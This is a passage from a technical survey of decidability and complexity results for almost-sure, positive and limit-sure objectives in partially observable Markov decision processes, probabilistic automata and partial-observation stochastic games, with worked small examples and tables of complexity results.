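If A accepts every word with probability at most 1/2, then in every round the dead end is at least as likely as the target. The agent therefore reaches the target with probability at most 1/2.

If A accepts some word with probability x above 1/2, the agent can use that word n times in every round. Each round then reaches the target with probability xⁿ and the dead end with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The ratio of these probabilities, (x/(1 − x))ⁿ, grows without limit as n increases. Most rounds reach neither, but the agent can play as many as it needs, so its probability of success gets arbitrarily close to 1 as n increases.

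For x = 0.51, 115 repetitions per round are enough to reach the target with probability 99%. But each round then leads to a decision with probability only 2.4 · 10⁻³⁴, so the agent needs about 4 · 10³³ rounds on average to reach one.

The value is therefore either 1 or at most 1/2. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) uses a similar construction to prove that no algorithm can answer "yes" whenever the value is 1 and "no" whenever it is at most 1/2, even if it may give any answer or run forever when the value lies in between. Rote found that the automata in the published versions also accept some incorrectly formatted words, but these lead to the target and the dead end with equal probability, so they do not affect the result.

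A limit-sure question about a probabilistic finite automaton A can be turned into a positive Büchi question. The agent plays an infinite sequence of words for A, and the process moves to a dead end as soon as A rejects one. If A has value 1, the agent can choose the nth word so that A rejects it with probability at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and so survive forever with positive probability. If the value is below 1, A rejects every word with at least some fixed positive probability, so the agent survives forever with probability 0. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, credits a simple reduction of this kind to the 2012 article by Baier and colleagues. The reduction gives a shorter proof that positive Büchi is undecidable, but it relies on the 2010 result, which came after the original proof.

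Belly and colleagues use the same idea in their five-state example. They replace Early and Ready with a copy of A, so that acting leads to Good if A is in an accepting state and to Bad otherwise. The agent wins almost surely if and only if A has value 1. The model still keeps returning visibly to Start, so even frequent full information about the state does not make every parity objective decidable.

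### Uncertain probabilities do not make the problem easier

Undecidability remains even when the exact transition probabilities are left unspecified. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) considers automata that list the possible transitions without their probabilities. Some of these automata have value 1 for certain choices of probabilities and not for others. The paper shows that even if an automaton is guaranteed to have value 1 either for all choices or for none, no algorithm can always tell which.

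Their proof starts from an automaton whose random choices are all fair coin flips, and simulates these flips with a coin of unknown bias λ. The simulation flips the biased coin twice, repeating until the two flips differ, and then uses the result. Heads followed by tails and tails followed by heads both have probability λ(1 − λ), so the result is fair whatever λ is. A second construction routes all the coin flips through one shared transition, so that they all have the same bias, and adds checks that prevent the agent from benefiting by breaking the simulation's rules.

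Algorithms based on belief supports fail on these problems because the answers depend on exact probabilities, but removing that dependence does not by itself make a problem decidable.

### What undecidability leaves possible

Undecidability means that no single algorithm stops with the correct answer on every POMDP. For any one POMDP, the answer is still yes or no, and a proof may be easy to find, as with P(λ). Undecidability can also arise with small models. Rote shows that the question whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/4 is undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states, when only the starting distribution varies. The same question is decidable for automata with two states.

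Some undecidable questions still allow a search that confirms every positive answer. For example, a program can look for a word with an acceptance probability above 1/2 by trying all words in order of length. It stops if it finds one and otherwise runs forever. The questions in this section are harder. Fijalkow reports that the value 1 problem and the question whether a probabilistic Büchi automaton accepts any word are both complete for the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by difficulty, so no program can confirm all the positive answers or all the negative answers to either one. By complementation, the same is true of almost-sure coBüchi.

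A program can still confirm many answers with the decidable cases from earlier sections. For a positive Büchi objective, two tests are available:

- The answer is yes if the process can reach a state from which an agent that knows the state can win the Büchi objective almost surely. The agent can then win by guessing, as for positive safety.
- The answer is no if even an agent that always sees the state cannot win with positive probability.

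Neither test settles P(λ). The second does not apply, because an agent that sees the state wins almost surely by waiting for r before it uses b. The first does not apply either, because a blind agent cannot win almost surely from any state, but it can win with positive probability by making its blocks longer and longer.

An agent can satisfy a coBüchi objective almost surely if it can almost surely reach a belief support from which it can avoid bad states forever. It cannot do so if it has no strategy that wins with positive probability, which an algorithm can check in exponential time.

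Another approach is to restrict the model. Gimbert and Oualhadj identified a first class of automata, the ♯-acyclic automata, for which the value 1 problem is decidable. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015) treats a larger class, the leaktight automata. Roughly, in these automata, tiny probabilities of moving between groups of states do not add up over many repetitions. Leaktight automata include every class for which the problem was then known to be decidable, and some of the results extend to infinite words.

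Almost-sure and positive winning also become decidable for all parity objectives if we restrict the agent's strategy to finite memory instead of restricting the model. This rules out the winning strategies in the five-state example and in P(λ), where the agent wins only by waiting longer and longer, which takes infinite memory.

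## Finite memory makes parity objectives decidable

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with omega-Regular Objectives*, proved that almost-sure and positive winning are EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives if the agent may use only finite memory:

| Objective | Almost-sure, any memory | Almost-sure, finite memory | Positive, any memory | Positive, finite memory |
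|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

For almost-sure Büchi and positive coBüchi the restriction changes nothing, because finite memory was already enough.

### What the restriction gives up

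A controller with k bits of storage has at most 2ᵏ memory states, so every controller that someone can build has finite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that, for practical purposes, the relevant question is whether any finite-memory strategy wins. If none does, a strategy with infinite memory may still win.

In the five-state example with Early and Ready, an agent that always waits for 30 signals in a row visits Bad about once in a billion rounds. It still visits Bad infinitely often, so it counts as losing, just like an agent that acts at random.

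The winning strategy waits longer in every round, but the number of memory states it needs grows very slowly over time. If each wait returns the process to Start with probability 1/2, round 60 alone takes more than 10¹⁸ steps on average, while the first 60 rounds together need fewer than 2,000 memory states. A small controller could therefore follow this strategy for longer than any machine will run. For some models, the restriction to finite memory rules out a strategy that would work in practice.

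### Six states that look alike

Belief-based strategies suffice for almost-sure safety, reachability and Büchi objectives, so algorithms on belief supports can decide them. Chatterjee and colleagues show with a small POMDP that belief-based strategies do not always suffice for coBüchi objectives, even when a finite-memory strategy wins.

The start state leads to each of six states, X, X′, Y, Y′, Z and Z′, with probability 1/6. All six give the same observation. The agent has two actions, a and b:

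| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z | X or Z |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′ | X′ or Z′ |

Where the table lists two successors, each has probability 1/2. The agent must visit Y and Y′ only finitely often.

Under either action, each of the six states has a possible predecessor among the six, so the belief support stays {X, X′, Y, Y′, Z, Z′} forever after the first step. A belief-based strategy must therefore play a with the same probability p at every step, which means it always plays a, always plays b, or mixes the two. In each case the process can get from any of the six states to any other, so it visits Y and Y′ infinitely often. It spends 40% of its time in those two states if the agent always plays the same action, and 33% at the best value of p, which is 1/2.

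An agent that alternates between a and b does much better. If the state is X when a is next, a moves the process to X′, b returns it to X, and this repeats forever. Likewise, if the state is Z when b is next, the process circles between Z and Z′. If the process is out of step, say in X when b is next, it moves to Y. From there it enters one of the two loops with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends up out of step again, so it eventually settles into a loop with probability 1. Over the infinite run, it visits Y or Y′ only 1.33 times on average.

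The problem remains even if the agent can see the bad states, which it cannot do in this example. In a second version, Y and Y′ also lead to a visible state B with probability 1/3, and B leads back to one of the six states at random. The objective is now to visit B only finitely often. Belief-based strategies visit B infinitely often, while the alternating agent visits it 0.5 times on average. If B is made absorbing, the alternating agent avoids it with probability 2/3, while every belief-based strategy reaches it with probability 1. Belief-based strategies can therefore fail for positive Büchi objectives too.

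### What the agent has to remember

The alternating agent never finds out which of the six states it is in. It can tell from its two-state memory which states would be in step. These are X and Z′ when a is next, and X′ and Z when b is next.

A finite-memory strategy turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain on pairs of a state and a memory state. A recurrent class is a set of pairs that the chain cannot leave and in which every pair is reachable from every other. With probability 1, the chain enters a recurrent class and then visits all of its pairs infinitely often. The strategy therefore wins a parity objective almost surely exactly when the largest priority is even in every reachable recurrent class. It wins with positive probability exactly when the largest priority is even in at least one reachable recurrent class.

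We call a state q settled in memory state m if the pair (q, m) belongs to a recurrent class. Besides the support, an agent needs to remember which states are settled and which recurrent classes the other states can reach.

### Merging memory states

Suppose that a finite-memory strategy σ wins, however many memory states it has. Chatterjee and colleagues turn it into a strategy of bounded size. They give each memory state m a label with three parts:

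- the current belief support;
- the set of states that are settled in m;
- for every state q, the priority sets of the recurrent classes that σ can reach from (q, m), where the priority set of a class is the set of priorities that occur in it.

Memory states with the same label merge into one. At each label, the new strategy chooses uniformly among the actions that σ plays in at least one of the merged states. After the next observation, it chooses uniformly among the labels that σ could have moved to.

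For example, a wasteful version of the alternating strategy might count from 0 to 99, playing a on even numbers and b on odd ones. All the even numbers have the same settled states, X and Z′, and all the odd ones have X′ and Z, so only two labels remain after the first step.

Playing more actions than σ did at any one moment could cause failure, as mixing a and b at random does in the six-state example. The labels prevent this mixing in that example, because memory states that play a have different settled states from those that play b. The general proof has three steps.

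1. Whatever σ can do in one step, the new strategy can do too. From any pair it can therefore still reach every kind of recurrent class on the label's list for the current state.
2. Each step of the new strategy copies a step of σ from some memory state with the same label. Under σ, a settled state has only settled successors, and the list of reachable priority sets never grows from one step to the next. Both facts therefore carry over to the new strategy.
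3. By step 1, a settled state is always within reach, so the process arrives in one with probability 1. The list for a settled state contains a single priority set, because σ cannot leave the class it is in. By step 2, no priority outside this set occurs afterward. By step 1, every priority in the set stays within reach, so each one occurs infinitely often.

The recurrent classes of the new strategy therefore have the same priority sets as those of σ. If σ wins almost surely, so does the new strategy, and likewise for winning with positive probability.

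### The memory bounds

A POMDP with |S| states and d priorities has at most 2^|S| supports and 2^|S| sets of settled states. Each state has 2^(2^d) possible lists of priority sets. Büchi and coBüchi objectives have two priorities, so each state has 16 possible lists, and the total is 2^(6·|S|) labels.

That is a large number of memory states, but a label takes up only six bits per POMDP state, or 120 bits for a POMDP with 20 states. The table that gives the actions for each label takes up most of the space.

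For larger d, the count is doubly exponential in the number of priorities. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by first reducing parity objectives to objectives with two priorities. For almost-sure winning they make about d/2 copies of the POMDP, numbered from 0, and the agent cannot see which copy it is in. With the largest priority deciding, the reduction works as follows:

- The process starts in copy 0. Whenever it visits a state with a priority above 2i in copy i, it moves on to copy i + 1 with probability 1/2.
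- Whenever it visits a state with priority exactly 2i in copy i, it moves to an absorbing good state with probability 1/2.
- The bad states of copy i are those with priority 2i − 1, and the new objective is to visit bad states only finitely often.

If the original strategy can reach a recurrent class whose largest priority is 2i − 1, the process has a positive chance of reaching that class in copy i and visiting bad states there infinitely often. If the largest priority of a class is 2i, the process cannot stay in copy i or below, because it repeatedly has a chance of moving to a later copy or to the good state. The bad states in later copies have priorities above 2i, so the class contains none of them.

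A strategy that wins in the copies also wins in the original POMDP with the same memory, and vice versa. Substituting d·|S|/2 states into the coBüchi bound gives 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states for parity. A similar reduction to Büchi objectives gives the same bound for positive winning. Exponential memory is unavoidable because the hidden loops with prime lengths already require it for reachability and safety.

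### A faster algorithm than trying every strategy

The bound already gives an algorithm that tries every strategy with at most that many memory states. Whether a finite-memory strategy wins depends only on which of its choices have positive probability, so there are finitely many cases to check. However, the number of cases is exponential in the number of memory states, which is exponential in |S|.

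The six-state example has seven states including the start, and the bound allows 2⁴² memory states, or about four trillion. Choosing a, b or both for each memory state gives 3 to the power 2⁴² combinations, which has about two trillion digits. In general, this method takes doubly exponential time.

Chatterjee and colleagues instead build the labels into the model. After each action and observation, the agent also chooses its next label, subject to rules that every merged strategy obeys. Breaking a rule leads to an absorbing losing state. The agent sees the label but not the true state. Because the label includes the support, the result is a belief-observation POMDP, like the graph of pairs used for almost-sure reachability. The agent needs no memory beyond the label, so the algorithm searches only for memoryless strategies, which takes time polynomial in the size of the new model.

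For almost-sure coBüchi the labels can be simpler. Every recurrent class that a winning strategy reaches contains only good states, so the third part of the label is the same for every state in the support and can be dropped. The label then records only the support and its settled states. Each state is outside the support, unsettled or settled, so there are at most 3^|S| labels. A settled state must not be bad, and all its possible successors must be settled. The agent may declare further states settled at any time.

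The algorithm then makes two computations, one inside the result of the other:

1. **Safety.** Repeatedly delete each label from which no action lets the agent keep to the rules and stay among the remaining labels. This is the greatest fixpoint from the safety algorithm.
2. **Reachability.** Within the remaining labels, run the almost-sure reachability algorithm. The targets are the pairs in which the true state is settled.

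If the agent can reach a settled state almost surely, it wins, because the rules keep the process among good states from then on. Conversely, a winning finite-memory strategy obeys the rules if the agent declares states settled when they really are. The strategy's Markov chain enters a recurrent class with probability 1, so the strategy also passes the second computation.

In the six-state example, the agent can declare any subset of X, X′, Z and Z′ settled, which gives 16 labels with the full support. The safety computation treats them as follows:

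| Settled states | Action a | Action b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed | stays |
| X, Z′ or both | allowed | can lead to Y or Y′ | stays |
| X′, Z or both | can lead to Y or Y′ | allowed | stays |
| Any other combination | can lead to Y or Y′ | can lead to Y or Y′ | deleted |

The reachability computation deletes none of the seven remaining labels. Once the agent has declared any state settled, the rules force it to alternate between a and b.

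The safety computation takes time linear in the size of the new model, and the reachability computation takes quadratic time. Including the reduction from parity, the total time is 2^O(d·|S|). The problem is EXPTIME-hard because parity includes reachability and safety as special cases.

In *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014) obtain the same complexity by a different method. They replace each random choice with a short game between one player who helps the agent and one who opposes it, then solve the resulting game with automata on infinite trees. Their result covers POMDPs as a special case and improves on a doubly exponential algorithm by Nain and Vardi.

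### Positive winning by guessing

A more direct method for positive winning extends the guessing argument from positive safety. If a finite-memory strategy meets a Büchi objective with positive probability, it can reach a pair (q, m) in a recurrent class that contains a target state. An agent that knows it is in q could start from memory state m and visit target states infinitely often with probability 1.

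So if a finite-memory strategy is positive winning, the process can reach a state from which an agent that knows the state wins almost surely. The last section used this condition as a test to confirm some positive answers. The test is exact for finite-memory strategies, because an agent that guesses needs only finite memory.

The method also works for parity objectives. For each even priority k, the algorithm looks for a reachable state from which an agent that knows the state can almost surely visit priority k infinitely often without visiting a larger priority. Making all states with larger priorities absorbing reduces this to an almost-sure Büchi problem.

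### Thresholds and limit-sure reachability

Restricting strategies to finite memory does not make every undecidable question decidable. One example is whether some strategy reaches a target with probability above 0.9. Any such strategy exceeds 0.9 within some finite number of steps, and an agent can store everything it observes during those steps in finite memory. The question therefore has the same answer with and without the restriction, so it remains undecidable.

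Limit-sure reachability stays undecidable for the same reason. In version B of the door example, a finite counter is enough for any permitted error probability, although a smaller error requires a larger counter. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that both undecidability results carry over to finite-memory strategies for all the richer objectives, which include reachability as a special case.

### Long-run average reward

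A similar boundary appears when the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and the objective concerns the long-run average. An *expected* average can hide failures, since a value of 1/2 may mean an average of 1 on half of the runs and 0 on the rest. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* therefore studies whether some strategy achieves an average of 1 with probability 1. This problem is undecidable with infinite memory but EXPTIME-complete with finite memory, where 2^(3·|S| + |A|) memory states are enough and |A| is the number of actions.

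Under a finite-memory strategy, the process spends a fixed positive share of its time in each pair of the recurrent class it reaches, so the average reward is 1 only if every reward in that class is 1. If rewards depend only on the state, requiring an average of 1 is therefore the coBüchi objective whose bad states have reward below 1. In the six-state example, with reward 0 in Y and Y′ and 1 elsewhere, belief-based strategies average between 0.60 and 0.67, and the alternating strategy averages 1.

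With infinite memory the two objectives differ, because an agent can keep passing through states with reward 0 if it does so more and more rarely. The undecidability proof uses this to encode the value 1 problem for a probabilistic finite automaton. A blind agent feeds the automaton a word and then submits it. If the automaton accepts, the process moves to a state Good with reward 1, and otherwise to a state Bad with reward 0. The agent can stay in either state as long as it likes before starting a new word. All other rewards are 0.

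If the automaton has value 1, the agent can choose words whose rejection probabilities shrink quickly, as in the reduction to positive Büchi, so that the process almost surely visits Bad only finitely often. The agent pushes the average toward 1 by making each stay much longer than everything before it and the next word combined. If the value is below 1, the automaton rejects every word with probability at least c, for some fixed c > 0, so the expected average is at most 1 − c.

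To win in this POMDP, a finite-memory agent has to stay in Good forever from some point on, so it wins only if the automaton accepts some word with probability exactly 1. An algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether such a word exists, whereas the value 1 problem is undecidable.

Lowering the required average makes the problem harder. Whether some strategy achieves an average above 1/2 with probability 1 is undecidable even with finite memory. In the proof, the agent again feeds words to a probabilistic automaton, but the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 while it reads. One final step gives reward 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. If the agent repeats a word that takes 2k steps to read and has acceptance probability μ, its long-run average is (k + μ)/(2k + 1) with probability 1. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when μ does. The problem is therefore undecidable, because it is undecidable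 whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

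## Models that reveal their state, and models with an adversary

Restricting the agent to finite memory makes parity objectives decidable, but it rules out strategies that win by waiting longer and longer. Belly and colleagues allow any strategy and instead restrict the model. They require that the agent repeatedly become certain of the state, so that its uncertainty cannot build up without limit.

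### Weak and strong revelation

A revelation is a moment when the belief support contains a single state, so the agent knows which state it is in. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every strategy, infinitely many revelations occur with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if, whenever action a can lead from q to q′, it can do so with an observation that occurs only on arrival in q′. Every strongly revealing POMDP is weakly revealing.

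The door example shows how strong and weak revelation differ. Version A is strongly revealing because every transition can reveal the state it leads to. Listening reveals the hazard's side with probability 0.1, and Exit and Bad are visible. If the model repeats, with Exit and Bad each leading back to L or R with probability 1/2, the reset does not reveal the new side, so the model is no longer strongly revealing. It is still weakly revealing, because every action at {L, R} has at least a 10% chance of leading to a revelation. Listening may reveal the side, and opening a door leads to a visible state. If the agent also had a 1% chance of seeing the hazard during the reset, the repeating model would be strongly revealing again.

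Version B has neither property, whether or not it repeats, because an agent that listens forever never learns the side. The one-shot version belongs to another class with decidable parity objectives, the multi-environment MDPs. In these, the agent's only uncertainty is which of several fully observed MDPs it is in.

Weak revelation can be very slow. Belly and colleagues describe a model with n + 2 states and a single action in which the belief support acts as a binary counter. The right signal lowers the counter by one, a signal with too high an index resets it to its maximum, and a revelation occurs only when the counter reaches zero. With 22 states, reaching zero takes at least 1,048,575 steps.

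### Giving each support the largest priority

Solving a parity objective on the belief-support MDP requires a priority for every support. Belly and colleagues use the largest priority among the states in the support.

This rule is unreliable in general. In the earlier example, a state s eventually moves to an absorbing state t that looks the same. If s has priority 2 and t has priority 1, the process ends up in t and the agent loses, but the support {s, t} has priority 2 forever, so the agent wins in the support MDP. If s has priority 1 and t has priority 0, the agent wins in the original model but loses in the support MDP. For coBüchi objectives, only false losses can occur, because a support with priority 0 contains no bad state.

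In a weakly revealing model, a win in the support MDP is always a win in the POMDP. Suppose a strategy that depends only on the current support wins in the support MDP. The process eventually settles into a set of supports that it keeps visiting, and this set must include a single-state support {q}. Each time the agent learns that it is in q, it has the same exact belief, so the future has the same probabilities. Let k be the largest priority in the set. After every return to {q}, the process has the same positive chance of visiting a state with priority k, so it visits such states infinitely often. The largest priority that recurs is therefore k for both the states and the supports.

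Reported losses are also correct if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2. The argument starts with an agent that has just learned its state and has a winning strategy from there.

- If the strategy can visit a state with priority 2, the support MDP can reach a support with priority 2. The agent can try again after each revelation, so it visits such supports infinitely often, and priority 1 no longer matters.
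- If the strategy never visits priority 2, it must visit priority 1 only finitely often. Revelations keep coming and there are finitely many states, so for some revealed state the risk of ever seeing priority 1 again can be made arbitrarily small. A safety objective with value 1 has an almost-sure winning strategy, as shown earlier. From that state the agent can therefore avoid priority 1 completely, and no later support contains a state with that priority.

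The argument fails for priorities 1, 2 and 3, because avoiding priority 3 forever may rule out visiting priority 2 infinitely often. Suppose version B repeats and each listen has a 1% chance of ending the round with a visible return to a start state, which makes the model weakly revealing. The agent must visit Exit (priority 2) infinitely often and Bad (priority 3) only finitely often, and all other states have priority 1. An agent that requires a larger lead in hints with each round before opening a door still wins almost surely. In the support MDP, however, opening a door at {L, R} always carries the same risk of reaching Bad, so the method reports a loss.

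### Where decidability ends

The results for almost-sure winning with unlimited memory are as follows:

| Priorities | All POMDPs | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (coBüchi) | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| 0, 1, 2 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| 1, 2, 3 | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

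In the decidable cases, the algorithm builds the belief-support MDP in exponential time, then solves an ordinary parity objective on it in time polynomial in the MDP's size. The resulting strategy is belief-based and needs no randomness. Positive winning with priorities 1, 2 and 3 is undecidable in weakly revealing models too.

Strong revelation helps because whenever the agent enters a state, it might be told which state it is in. A winning strategy must still win after such an announcement, so it can lead only to states from which an agent that knows its state can win. The agent also no longer has to act on strong but inconclusive evidence. If listening in version B occasionally revealed the side for certain, the agent could wait for that instead of counting hints.

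An algorithm can check strong revelation in polynomial time by inspecting each transition. Weak revelation is a condition on all strategies, and checking it is EXPTIME-complete. The obvious method adds the belief support to the state, then checks whether some strategy has a positive probability of seeing only finitely many revelations. This means solving an exponential-time problem on an exponentially large model. Belly and colleagues remove one of the two exponentials by using the algorithm described earlier for avoiding a set of belief supports with positive probability.

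### A one-sided test for any POMDP

The results can also help rule out winning strategies in POMDPs that are not revealing. Any POMDP becomes strongly revealing if every transition is given a small chance of revealing the new state in addition to the usual observation. An algorithm can then decide whether some strategy wins a parity objective almost surely in the modified model. If no strategy does, then none does in the original either, because an agent could use a winning strategy for the original in the modified model and ignore the extra information.

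A faster test of the same kind reveals the state at every step, which gives a fully observed MDP solvable in polynomial time. Belly and colleagues recommend trying this test first and adding occasional announcements only if it finds a winning strategy.

The test with occasional announcements takes more computation than the test with full observation, but it rules out more models. Suppose a visible start state leads to L or R, and the agent has to open a door at once without listening. The agent always reaches Exit with full observation, but with occasional announcements it sometimes has to guess. No strategy then wins almost surely, so the test correctly gives a negative answer for the original model.

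A positive answer for the modified model does not determine whether the agent can win almost surely in the original. In version B, the announcements let the agent wait until it knows the side, so it can win almost surely in the modified model, but no strategy does so in the original.

### A comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Belly and colleagues implemented their algorithm and compared it with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, on the four-state revealing tiger problem mentioned earlier. Each listen gives the correct hint with probability 0.8, the wrong hint with probability 0.15, and proof of the tiger's side with probability 0.05. An agent that waits for proof listens 20 times on average and never opens the wrong door.

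The learners received the current belief support as input, which is all that a winning strategy needs here. They trained for 10,000 time steps with default settings and a reward of 100 for a good event and −1 for a bad one. The comparison used 500 simulations of 500 steps each and measured, at each step, the time since the most recent bad event that no later good event had made up for. The exact algorithm did better than all three learners, even after moderate effort to tune the rewards and settings.

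This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general because it comes from one tiny problem and a short training run, and a penalty of a hundredth of the reward does little to discourage guessing. The exact algorithm also started from a complete description of the model, which the learners lacked. The experiment does show that a learner can miss a simple winning strategy even when its input contains everything the strategy requires.

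### Values in strongly revealing models

Version B is limit-sure winning but not almost-sure winning. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a strongly revealing model. For every parity objective, some strategy attains the best possible probability of winning, so a value of 1 means some strategy wins almost surely. Limit-sure winning is therefore EXPTIME-complete in these models.

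Their proof replaces the parity objective with a simpler goal, which is to reach a target state and know it. Let v(b) be the best probability of achieving this goal from belief b. It satisfies

v(b) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | b, a) · v(bₐₒ),

where bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o. Call an action reliable at b if it attains the maximum. Since there are finitely many actions, every belief has at least one reliable action.

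An agent that plays only reliable actions keeps the expected value of v constant. If it also eventually learns either that it is in a target, where v is 1, or that it can no longer reach one, where v is 0, then its probability of ending in a target is v(b). Asadi and colleagues show that in a strongly revealing model, an agent that chooses uniformly among the reliable actions eventually learns one of these two things with probability 1.

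Version B lacks this last property. The value is 1 at every belief that leaves both sides possible. Opening a door would lower the value, so listening is the only reliable action. An agent that plays only reliable actions therefore listens forever and never reaches Exit.

For a parity objective, the targets are the states from which an agent that knows its state wins almost surely. The algorithm first finds these states, then approximates the highest probability with which the agent can be told that it has reached one. Because reliable play ends quickly enough, the algorithm can cut the process off after a finite number of steps and compute values only on a finite grid of beliefs. For any fixed error tolerance, the computation takes exponential time, the same upper bound as for almost-sure winning.

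### Adding an opponent

In a POMDP, chance alone determines what happens after the agent acts. A stochastic game with partial observation adds an opponent who also chooses actions, and each player may see only part of the state. An almost-sure winning strategy must win with probability 1 against every strategy of the opponent.

Revelation helps less in games. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure coBüchi is undecidable for games even if every transition has a chance of revealing its end state. They point to a stronger condition, studied by Berwanger and Mathew in 2017, that makes parity games decidable. It requires that, from every point, a revelation is certain to occur within a bounded number of steps.

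Reachability games are decidable without any revelation. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, consider an agent that wants to reach a target and an opponent that wants to prevent it. Each player receives private signals and remembers its own actions, but sees neither the other's signals nor the other's actions. For every starting distribution, exactly one of three cases holds:

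- The agent can reach the target with probability 1.
- The opponent can keep the process away from the target on every run.
- Both players can win with positive probability, whatever the other does.

In an example of the last case, the opponent hides the hazard behind one of the two doors, and the agent opens one without listening. Each player can guarantee itself a 1/2 probability of winning by choosing a door at random.

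Deciding whether the opponent has a sure win takes exponential time. If any strategy gives the agent a positive chance of winning against every opponent strategy, then choosing at random among all actions does too. The algorithm therefore treats the agent's moves as random and computes the safety fixpoint over the opponent's belief supports.

Deciding whether the agent wins almost surely is harder. The agent tracks its support on the assumption that it has not yet reached the target, and it must keep every state from which the opponent wins surely out of this support. Avoiding those states may prevent the agent from reaching the target, so it must avoid further supports as well. The algorithm keeps adding supports to avoid until it finds no more. Because the opponent does not know the agent's support, the algorithm has to work with sets of pairs, each consisting of a state and a support that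 the agent may hold. There are doubly exponentially many such sets, and the algorithm runs in doubly exponential time. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, a later paper by the same three researchers, extends the analysis to Büchi games. If the agent cannot win a Büchi game almost surely, the opponent has a strategy that makes the agent fail with positive probability.

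### Robust POMDPs

An adversary can also represent uncertainty about the transition probabilities. A robust POMDP gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and an adversarial environment picks one from the set at every step. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that robust POMDPs and partially observable stochastic games reduce to each other in polynomial time. The result assumes that each set is a polytope and that the environment can choose separately for every state and action.

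Making the corners of each polytope the opponent's actions turns a robust POMDP into a game. Suppose a listen in version A reveals the side with an unknown probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The opponent then has two actions, 0.05 and 0.2, and can produce any value in between by randomizing between them. The agent still wins almost surely, because every listen succeeds with probability at least 0.05. If the range started at 0, the opponent could make every listen fail, and the agent could no longer win almost surely.

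Through this equivalence, known results about games carry over to robust POMDPs. Almost-sure safety is EXPTIME-complete, and almost-sure coBüchi is undecidable. Almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives are EXPTIME-complete if the environment sees the full state. In August 2026, Latha and colleagues listed both as open for an environment with partial observation, although Bertrand and colleagues had published in 2008 an algorithm for reachability games with partial observation on both sides.

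### What the agent remembers about its own actions

The two papers do not contradict each other, because their agents have different information. In the games of Bertrand and colleagues, the agent remembers which actions it has played. In the robust POMDPs of Latha and colleagues, the agent's strategy depends only on its past observations. It may choose an action at random, but it learns which one it played only if a later observation reveals it.

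Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, give separate results for the two assumptions. For almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives, these are:

| Model | Agent sees its own actions | Agent does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP, no opponent | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Opponent sees everything | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
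| Opponent has partial observation | 2EXPTIME-complete | Open |

Here, 2EXPTIME-complete is the counterpart of EXPTIME-complete for doubly exponential time.

In a POMDP, it makes no difference whether an agent can see which actions its randomization selects, because a deterministic strategy is always enough and an agent that follows one can work out its past actions from its observations. Against an opponent, the agent may have to randomize, and then it matters whether it sees the selected actions.

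To see this, suppose we add a second step to the earlier game, in which the agent tries each round to match the opponent's hidden choice between two levers. After a match, a light comes on, and the agent must pull the same lever again to escape. Pulling the other lever locks the exit permanently. An agent that sees its own actions can pull a random lever each round and repeat its choice when the light comes on. It matches the opponent after two rounds on average and escapes with probability 1.

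An agent that does not see its own actions cannot do this. If the light comes on when it might have pulled either lever, it risks pulling the wrong one next. To avoid that risk, it must choose its lever in each round without randomizing. The opponent can then always prevent a match, as in the earlier game.

Chatterjee and Doyen prove that when the agent cannot see its own actions and the opponent also has partial observation, almost-sure reachability can require a number of memory states given by a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on) whose height grows with the model. This refuted an earlier claim that belief-based strategies suffice, which a doubly exponential algorithm had relied on. Strategies without randomness need such towers even when the agent sees the whole state and only the opponent's view is limited. Exponential memory is enough when only the agent's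 view is limited. Better information lets the agent win from more states, but winning from some of those additional states takes far more memory.

Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless report that finite memory is always sufficient for almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives in these games. If the agent has an almost-surely winning strategy, a program can therefore find one by trying finite-memory strategies one after another. Once the program fixes the agent's strategy, the opponent faces an ordinary POMDP, and the algorithms for positive safety and positive coBüchi decide whether the opponent can make the agent fail with positive probability. No known procedure confirms every case in which the agent has no such strategy. For robust POMDPs in which each observation includes the agent's last action, the question is decidable, because the agent then has the same information as in the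 decidable games.

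## Searching the space of belief supports

The fixpoint algorithms described so far start from all belief supports and delete the losing ones. If 40 states produce the same observation, there are more than a trillion supports, too many to list. A program can avoid listing them all by exploring only the supports that can occur, by storing sets of supports in a compact diagram, or by keeping only the largest winning supports.

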